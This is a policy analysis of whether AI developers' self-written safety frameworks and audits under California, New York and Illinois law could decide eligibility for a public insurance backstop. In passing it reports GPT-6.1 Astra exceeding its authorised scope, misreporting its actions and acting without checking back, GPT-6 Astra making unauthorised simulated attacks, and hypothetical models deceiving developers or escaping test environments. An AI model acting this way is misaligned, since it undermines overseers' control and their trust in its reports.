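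SaferAI measured a young industry against an aspirational benchmark, so the low scores are less alarming than they look. The differences between companies matter more for an eligibility test. Amazon scored 74 percent on security measures against model theft, for nearly three pages of detail that included the encryption standards it uses. xAI scored 0 percent for stating that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". If Amazon switched to weaker encryption without updating its framework, an investigator could point to the broken promise, but it would be much harder to show that xAI's security was not "appropriate".

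These standards are also often vague where an insurer would most need precision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it will accept. Most use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs without breaking a promise. A backstop would then face higher risk from all of them at once.

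These scores measure what companies write, which can differ from what they do. A company with a thin framework may have excellent unpublished safeguards, and one with a detailed framework may ignore it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports test results, although its framework promised to share them. The study also doesn't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company could get credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high.

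Other rankings differ, partly because they cover more than frameworks. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the AI Lab Watch project gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 percent.

### Promises that companies have changed

Several developers have weakened their promises even though no insurance cover depended on them. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version replaced this with a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that xAI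 removed the thresholds for this reason.

OpenAI dropped a commitment that would be especially useful to a backstop. An early version of its framework set up a team effort to look for new categories of risk, because the listed ones were "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that SaferAI scored no longer included this commitment, and neither did the other companies' frameworks. A developer can now comply fully with its framework without looking for unforeseen kinds of disaster.

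Anthropic, the company with the highest score, made the largest change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

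Unlike xAI, Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also adds some obligations in a new chapter on risk reports, with rules on how outside reviewers get access and what they must cover. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, still concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. Outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than before, but they have fewer fixed promises to enforce.

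The framework's changelog lists four more versions by July 8. Some of these revisions may be minor, but a one-year insurance policy that began on February 1, 2026, would have spanned six versions of the framework in just over five months. An insurer that based its price on the first version would have relied on a pause commitment that lasted 23 more days.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies' own standards can hold back a valuable product. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected to offer the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, where it would have done more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

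Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One covered whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model also tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

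The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 had a real downside. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came the day before an OpenAI developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. This is good evidence that the standards developers write for themselves sometimes constrain them.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence for using these standards as an eligibility test. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to hold back the model only if the company's published framework did. If the standard the model failed to meet was purely internal, OpenAI could have released the model, made the required disclosures and stayed eligible, just as it would have by shelving the model.

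It is also unclear how strict the standard was. Jackson points out that on the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A company that judges each model against the previous one may reject a new model for being worse while still selling a dangerous one.

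Jackson says OpenAI made the right decision but argues that no private company should make it, because rivals may not be as careful. A backstop would make this problem more expensive for the public. If OpenAI gave up a release and a competitor with weaker standards went ahead with its own, the government would be insuring both companies, and the competitor would be more likely to make a claim.

### The critics and the defence

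Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues against self-written standards in its paper on SB 53 as a federal law. It says a large company could publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. A company could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework.

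The committee's phrase "whether and how" supports ARI's reading of the California law. ARI's example is unlikely in practice, because a company that admitted to doing nothing would embarrass itself and create evidence for anyone who later sued it for negligence. But developer B's framework would cause much less embarrassment. ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set minimum standards based on the best commitments in the industry. SaferAI's figures suggest this could achieve a lot, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

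The defence comes mainly from the experts who shaped California's approach. Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) after he vetoed SB 1047. The report recommends a policy of "trust but verify", which builds on companies' expertise and has independent parties check their claims. It also warns that governments need ways to adapt their thresholds as the technology changes.

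*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, applies the same reasoning to that law. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Legislators who fix rules too early may entrench ineffective ones, but waiting may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for better rules later. Scott Singer, who was the report's lead writer alongside twelve others, also helped write the California report and the commentary with Phillips-Robins, so the three are not independent endorsements.

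### From disclosure to insurance

This is a strong defence of a disclosure law, because even a bad framework is useful under one. If B publishes two vague pages, its customers, journalists and the legislature learn that it promises very little, and they can respond. But a backstop that accepts compliance with the law as proof of eligibility would give B billions of dollars of cover on the basis of the same framework.

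Developers' expertise only partly justifies letting them write the standards for a public backstop. They probably know best how to test their models, and a government that dictated the method could easily choose a poor one. But expertise in measuring a risk doesn't determine how much of it the public should pay for, and a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough has little financial reason to count losses that the government would pay. It therefore makes sense to let developers propose the tests and have someone else set the pass mark.

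Outdated rules are a more relevant worry for an insurance backstop, but insurers usually renew cover every year, which gives an agency a regular opportunity to revise its conditions. Developers can update their own standards even faster, but they can also use that freedom to weaken them.

The defence also depends on verification, which SB 53 largely lacks because the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Audits would help catch a company that lied about its tests, but they wouldn't help with developer B, because an honest auditor would have to confirm that the half-hour meeting took place.

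A risk-based fee like the one Trout proposes could make B pay more than A. But if the fee depended on scores for published frameworks, the government would have to decide whether Meta deserved a score of 21 percent or 5 percent, and companies would have a reason to write better frameworks without building safer models.

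## What counts as proof of compliance

A legislature that let developers write their own standards would still have to find out whether the developers met them. After a catastrophe, a backstop's administrator would need a document showing that the developer was eligible on the day of the loss, but most existing documents prove very little.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists the evidence an administrator might accept, from weakest to strongest, when a developer applying for cover says it complies with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

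| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company has named its owners and contacts and paid its fees | Everything about safety |
| A regulator's silence | No regulator has publicly accused the company | Whether any regulator looked |
| A published framework | The company has made certain promises | Whether it keeps them |
| The developer's statement | The company claims to keep its promises and risks a penalty for lying | Whether the claim is true |
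| An outside audit | Somebody independent compared the claim with internal records | Whether the promises are any good, unless the auditor judges that too |
| An official finding | A regulator or court decided whether the company complied | Usually, everything beyond the duty or incident in dispute |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A statement of compliance is a claim about what the developer did, while a framework only describes what it should have done. But a framework is a fixed text that anyone can read, and a statement may be a single sentence on a form. The statement is also only as informative as the framework behind it. Developer B from the earlier example, which promises only to hold a meeting before each release, could truthfully state that it complies.

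Silence from a regulator sounds reassuring, but its value depends on how often the regulator catches violators. Imagine 100 developers, of which 80 comply and 20 do not, and suppose the attorney general catches one violator in ten. Two developers face an accusation and 98 hear nothing. Of those 98, 80 comply:

80 / 98 ≈ 82 percent

Before checking the enforcement record, the administrator would have estimated an 80 percent chance that a given developer complied. Finding no enforcement action raises that estimate by less than two percentage points. If an audit of 100 developers caught 14 of the 20 violators and passed all 80 compliant ones, 93 percent of the developers that passed (80 of 86) would be compliant.

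A company's statement that it complies can be false without the company knowing, and penalties for lying can't fix that. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. During those months, a manager at Anthropic could have sincerely signed a statement that the filter was working. That statement might have been lawful, because both state laws excuse false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

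### What the two state laws supply

SB 53 and the RAISE Act produce the four weaker kinds of evidence, though only New York's law produces a registration. Neither law requires an audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the yearly audit that Illinois will require has "no analog in California or New York law". *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts independent verification with developers' own documents and self-reported compliance.

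An administrator couldn't easily find the missing information in public sources. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and a developer can redact the documents it publishes. If a framework said "We will not release a model that exceeds [redacted] on our cyberattack test," the administrator could confirm that the company has a limit but couldn't tell whether a particular model exceeded it.

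A backstop could partly get around the public-records exemptions by asking the developer for its own copies of its incident reports and for the unredacted framework, because the exemptions only limit what the state has to release. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so it should exist, but five years may be too short. If victims sue in the fourth year after an accident and the case takes three years, the document needed to settle the developer's eligibility could be gone before the government has to pay.

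Copies also don't help with an incident that the developer never reported. The administrator would receive nothing, just as it would from a developer that had no incidents.

Official findings are the strongest evidence, but under the state laws they come only from enforcement. An attorney general who suspects a violation can sue, and a court can then rule that the developer broke the law. A compliant developer has no procedure for requesting a ruling that it complied. A backstop could therefore use official findings to exclude developers, but not to admit them.

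### The enforcement record to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 has become public. California's November suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law instead. A judgment against OpenAI might show that it was careless, but an administrator couldn't treat a judgment either way as proof that OpenAI had violated or complied with SB 53.

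New York has no enforcement record because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. In the EU, the AI Office has demanded information from several developers, but accounts up to December 2 describe no fine or formal finding.

The offices responsible are small. New York's DIGIT announced its first full-time hire only in September, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began in August.

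These offices also have to compete with developers for a small number of experts. According to the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, one author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report also says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

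So few people are looking for violations that they may detect fewer than one in ten. An administrator therefore shouldn't infer much from the lack of penalties.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring better evidence. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. It copies California's computing threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, so it should reach the same large developers. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year.

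The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. The Illinois statute requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which contains the duties to write, publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, summarise the risks of internal use, and avoid false statements. Under that wording, an auditor would check whether developer A ran the 200 hours of monthly testing it had promised and whether developer B held its meeting, without deciding whether the models are safe. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois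 Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining "model risks and mitigations".

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. If the managers at B's half-hour meeting had no authority to delay a release, a good auditor would probably report that. But B could still pass, because it never promised to give them that authority.

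The audit does not cover incident reporting, because that requirement is in a different section of the Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the Act's wording is narrower. A developer could hide a critical safety incident from the state and still receive a clean audit, unless hiding it also broke a promise in the developer's framework or made one of its statements false. This omission is serious for an insurer because past incidents are some of the best evidence about future ones.

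The Illinois audit is better than a strict pass-or-fail rule in one respect, because a backstop that accepted the auditor's conclusion would give developers less reason to delete their promises. The auditor has to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", list material deviations and explain the reasons for them. An auditor could record that developer A missed its August tests and still conclude that A substantially complied.

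Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act still allows redactions if either office asks for access. Yet it exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that the legislature expected the state to obtain one sometimes. The developer must keep a full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. A backstop could make access to that copy a condition of coverage.

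The first audit reports may not be published until 2029. The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hired its first auditor on December 1, 2028, and received the report on March 1, 2029, could publish it as late as March 31, 2029. If one of its models then caused a $15 billion accident in June, the administrator would have an audit of the company's conduct in 2028 but no evidence about at least the five months before the accident. Financial audits have the same limitation, but a company's accounts usually change more slowly than its models.

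### Auditors in California and under the White House accord

In 2026, California decided to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to use them. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on the same day. SB 813 sets out how "independent verification organizations" can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029. SB 813 became law on September 9, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

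WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) groups California with Connecticut and Virginia as states "imposing" a recognised auditing framework. That word is a little strong, because Senator McNerney's office describes his bill, SB 813, as voluntary, so developers can choose not to order an assessment.

It is not yet clear whether these assessments will test safety. McNerney's office says the law is a way to assess AI's safety risks, whereas CIO Dive describes assessments of legal compliance. An earlier version of the bill dealt with this difference explicitly. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have created a commission to write two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have covered whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards would have covered whether it substantially exceeded them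 and reflected emerging best practice. The enacted law puts the scheme under the Government Operations Agency instead.

How useful an assessment is to a backstop depends on which standard the assessor uses. A verification organisation that confirms compliance with SB 53 is confirming that the developer follows its own framework, so developer B qualifies again. An assessment against something like the advanced standards would be the first of these documents to show an insurer that a company does more than the law requires.

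AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, not AI systems. A version that AGORA summarised in *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* before the bill passed would have required auditors to enrol, banned conflicts of interest and had the Government Operations Agency handle reports of misconduct. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't keep a list of people who have it, so a developer there might cite an auditor's Californian registration as evidence.

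The federal commitment has the earliest deadline. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31.

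The pledge calls for "auditors or evaluators," so a company could apparently satisfy it with either. An auditor compares what a company did with a rule, while an evaluator tests a model or weighs a risk. Companies also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so they have to choose without knowing what the standards will require. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that hired a lenient auditor and kept the report private might break no law.

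| | What the auditor checks | Who sees the result | When the first will exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Adherence to the framework and related duties, plus internal controls | The public and the state, with redactions | 2028 or early 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Compliance with state law, and perhaps safety | The company that orders it; wider access depends on the scheme's rules | 2027 at the earliest |
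| White House accord | Unsettled, with control standards due in January 2027 | No duty to publish announced | Auditors hired by the end of 2026, with results probably in 2027 |

A backstop that opened in 2027 would therefore have no legally required audit to rely on. It might be able to rely on voluntary audits, and the most thorough example so far comes from Anthropic.

### METR's review of Anthropic

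Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, including by automating research and development. In 2026 METR reviewed several sections of these reports.

The earliest of these reviews shows why outside readers are useful. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

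An administrator who asked only "Did the outside reviewer agree?" would have received a yes and missed all of this.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions.

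METR reviewed the section on automated research in much more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and took no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

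This access mattered because the public and private versions of the August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

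Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, and a court would probably struggle to call it materially false. But someone who read only that sentence would have been much more confident than Anthropic was. An administrator who relied on published statements would have the same limited view of every developer.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it looked to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as if the company had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the policy and METR's evidence. On November 10, Anthropic declared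 in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

A risk assessment can reasonably call a conclusion "plausible", but an insurance claim needs a more definite finding. Suppose a framework required extra safeguards once AI doubled the speed of research. A developer without those safeguards would be compliant at a factor of 1.97 and noncompliant at 2.01. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, which measures something slightly different, found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. If eleven weeks inside the company can't establish whether the figure is above or below 2, an administrator deciding eligibility for $10 billion of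 cover won't be able to establish it from a form.

The threshold may not have legal force, because it belongs to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which may not be part of the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

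This arrangement serves the public fairly well, because readers at least know that something is missing. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR thought they left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A backstop administrator would have less reason than an ordinary reader to accept the redactions, because it could promise confidentiality and would be committing public money.

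METR's review also differs from an Illinois audit in what it examined. METR judged a risk and a threshold, but it didn't certify that Anthropic had kept each of its commitments. An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a developer kept its commitments rather than judge its risks and thresholds. A backstop's administrators would need both kinds of review to determine whether a developer was both honest and careful.

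Such reviews would take a lot of people. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is 27.5 person-weeks, and most of that time went to one kind of risk at one company. If four kinds of risk at five developers each took as long, a single round of reviews would need 550 person-weeks, or more than ten people working for a year. The AI Office's evaluation unit could just about manage that if it dropped much of its other work, but New York's new office could not.

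Thorough reviews also take time. METR published its view of the July 15 models on November 5, 113 days later. An administrator would have to either leave each new model uninsured for almost four months while waiting for a review like this or insure it on the developer's word.

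## What changes when disclosure becomes a condition of cover

An administrator who can't spend months examining each developer has to rely mostly on what developers disclose and what regulators find. A developer that sends California an honest incident report today risks embarrassment and perhaps a fine. If its eligibility for a backstop depended on the same report, it could lose billions of dollars of cover, so it might word the report differently or not send it.

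### Reporting less

Reporting an incident is part of complying with the state laws, so a report wouldn't automatically end a developer's cover, but what it reveals could put that cover at risk. Suppose a model deceives its developer, and engineers discover that a month earlier someone had switched off the monitoring promised in the company's framework. An honest report would give the state proof that the company broke its framework.

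In the earlier example, a year of free cover was worth $10 million to a developer, and California's maximum penalty was $1 million. Suppose a report like this one costs the developer its cover half the time, and the state discovers one hidden incident in ten. Ignoring lawsuits, reputation and any fine for the monitoring failure itself, the expected costs are:

| | Reporting | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
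| No backstop | Nothing | $0.1 million |
| Developer loses cover for breaches that its report reveals | $5 million | $1.1 million |
| Developer loses cover only for hiding an incident | Nothing | $1.1 million |

Under the middle rule, the developer saves money by hiding the incident unless the chance of discovery is above about 45 percent. Under the last rule, the developer has a stronger reason to report than it had before the backstop. So tying money to disclosure can improve reporting, as long as the developer loses the money for hiding an incident rather than for admitting one.

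Workers' compensation is a close parallel, because some schemes charge employers less when their workers make fewer claims. The Safety Mag reported that Harry Arthurs, who reviewed the funding of Ontario's scheme, recommended abolishing these discounts unless the province's insurance board acted aggressively against employers who discourage claims. It also reported that he heard 50 to 60 accounts from workers but cautioned that most of the evidence was anecdotal. The Institute for Work & Health points out that no jurisdiction can systematically identify suppressed claims, because the people involved intend to hide them.

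Hospitals provide somewhat better evidence about organisations. *A mixed-methods study of hospital-acquired infections in Mongolia* found infections in 50 of 933 patients at two hospitals and concluded that official statistics understated the problem. Staff said hospitals underreported mainly because the health ministry marked them down for infections and inspectors penalised them. The study had no comparison group of unpenalised hospitals, but the staff's explanation carries some weight because they were describing their own institutions.

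### Aviation's protection for people who report

The FAA faces this problem because it punishes pilots who break its rules but also wants to hear about their mistakes before they cause a crash. It started a reporting programme in 1975, which most aviation organisations opposed because they distrusted the agency. In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA to receive the reports, remove identifying details and pass on the lessons.

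The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. A pilot who breaks a rule avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years, and the pilot can prove they reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation or of when they should have noticed it. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. The FAA will not use the report as evidence, but it can still use other evidence to find that the pilot broke the rule.

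Most of the evidence suggests that such protection increases reporting, though each piece has a weakness. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the FAA withdrew immunity from an earlier near-miss reporting scheme after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. When NASA took over the later 1975 programme, reports rose about tenfold. Both claims come from industry witnesses who wanted Congress to preserve the immunity. The 1975 programme also seems to have waived punishment before NASA took over, so much of the tenfold rise may have come from pilots trusting NASA more than the FAA.

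Denmark's experience separates the effects of confidentiality and immunity a little better. In 1997 its aviation authority had to reveal the contents of reports under a freedom of information law, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament made reports confidential and barred prosecution of reporters based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes an increase of more than 75 percent in flight reports over the next two years. But the same law made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

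Flight International reported in 2004 that incident reports by Dutch air traffic controllers halved after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 runway incident. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had not seen a similar fall across the continent.

Immunity also has drawbacks. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it, complaining that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond's figures probably overstate the damage. A congressman who examined the blocked cases found that about 28 percent failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed, and that other FAA shortcomings explained another 40 percent.

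In 1979, the FAA narrowed the protection it gives for incident reports. A report had protected everyone involved in the incident, but now it protects only the person who files it. CSIS says pilots and controllers now submit tens of thousands of reports a year, so the limits don't seem to have ruined the system.

### Protecting developers' reports

Several writers want similar protection for AI. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that incident reporting may work better with safe harbours, which shield those who report from some penalties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and fix it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. CSIS proposes compulsory reporting of severe incidents and a voluntary database with a safe harbour for routine ones. Compulsory reporting can coexist with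 protection for those who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that EU aviation law requires reports while limiting punishment of the people who make them.

Aviation's reporting terms would need changes before they suited AI developers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build frontier models. Even with the company's name removed, a report about a new coding agent that escaped its test environment would identify the developer to anyone who follows the news. To protect developers, the law would therefore have to limit how the backstop agency uses their reports.

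The five-year condition would also be too strict. A careful pilot may go a whole career without a violation, whereas a developer with thousands of staff will break some promise fairly often. The earlier example of a developer with 40 checkable commitments, each with a 99 percent chance of being kept in a given year, shows the difficulty. Its chance of five clean years is:

0.99^200 ≈ 13 percent

A backstop could instead withhold protection from a developer that repeats the same kind of breach. That would also discourage companies from filing a report for every minor lapse just to protect themselves, as the airline did.

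The largest gap is in what developers must report. Aviation's protection mainly covers mistakes that hurt nobody, but the state laws require few reports of such near misses. A safe harbour for developers would therefore have to cover voluntary reports too.

### Regulators who hesitate

A regulator may be less willing to find a violation if the finding would end billions of dollars of cover. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. If California's attorney general agreed, the state could seek a penalty, but it would be very small for a company of OpenAI's size. If backstop cover depended on compliance, the same finding might also leave OpenAI's customers and potential victims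 unprotected.

The pressure would be greatest after an accident. If a federal backstop depended on compliance with SB 53, California would have a reason to avoid finding that the developer had broken the law, because that finding could cost Californian victims their federal compensation. The federal agency would save money if a violation were found, so neither would be an ideal judge of whether the developer had complied.

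US health care shows that this kind of reluctance is realistic. A company convicted of major health care fraud is automatically excluded from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. CNN reported in 2010 that prosecutors had avoided convicting the drug maker Pfizer over illegal marketing because they feared that exclusion would destroy the company, disrupt patients' supply of its drugs and cost jobs. A subsidiary that existed only on paper pleaded guilty instead. The settlement still cost Pfizer $2.3 billion, but the automatic penalty was too severe for prosecutors to use.

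The best response is to make the consequences of a finding less severe. Under the FAA's current policy, an inspector can record a violation without imposing a fine or suspension, and the finding counts against the pilot next time. A backstop agency could likewise record a developer's breach and keep the cover in place while the company has 60 days to correct it. Regulators would then have less reason to ignore small violations, and insurers would learn about problems earlier.

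### Credit ratings and false assurance

Insurers and customers may check developers less carefully once the government has accepted them for a backstop. Some insurers do their own checks. CSIS reports that Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, and that underwriters at another insurer, Beazley, ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. Relying on a list of eligible developers would take less work, even if the list showed only that each company had published a framework and apparently followed it. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that insurers will require "symbolic safeguards" that reduce legal exposure without making AI safer. Government acceptance could make such safeguards more convincing.

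Credit ratings are the best-known example of a private judgement that regulators came to rely on too heavily. Rating agencies such as Moody's publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay. In 1936, US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began using ratings from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. Later rules used ratings to limit what money-market funds could buy.

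A high rating therefore became valuable even if it contained no useful information, because it let regulated investors buy a bond or hold less capital against it. The law professor Frank Partnoy called this a "regulatory license". Since the 1970s, the companies that issue bonds have also paid for most ratings, which gives the agencies a reason to please them.

In the years before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities, and the rating agencies gave many of them the top rating, triple-A. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, the agencies cut many of those ratings. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

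Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act. It gave federal agencies a year to review their rules for references to credit ratings, and required them to replace those references with standards of creditworthiness that they considered appropriate. The process was slow, and the SEC did not remove the references from Regulation M, one of its trading rules, until 2023.

Economists have found good evidence that regulation made credit ratings more valuable. In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, DBRS, which was already rating companies. Its ratings now counted under the rules, but recognition gave investors no new information about the borrowers. A 2010 paper by Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that a company's borrowing costs then fell by 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which DBRS rated it above the other agencies. Investors accepted these lower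 returns because of the rating's regulatory status.

It is harder to show that this made ratings worse. Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris (2013) built a model in which an agency stops gathering information and inflates ratings if the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough. With a smaller advantage, ratings can become more or less informative. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace (2018) studied securities backed by commercial mortgages. In 2002, regulators loosened capital requirements for those with high ratings. Agencies kept reducing the loss cushion they required for top ratings, and if they had still required the cushions of 2000, the senior bonds in most 2005 deals would have avoided losses. But the cushions had been shrinking since 1996, so the rule change can't explain the whole decline.

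Regulators' reliance on credit ratings probably made the failure worse without being its only cause. Regulators relied on corporate bond ratings too, and those held up much better. The mortgage securities were newer and more complex, and the rating agencies badly underestimated how many loans could default at once.

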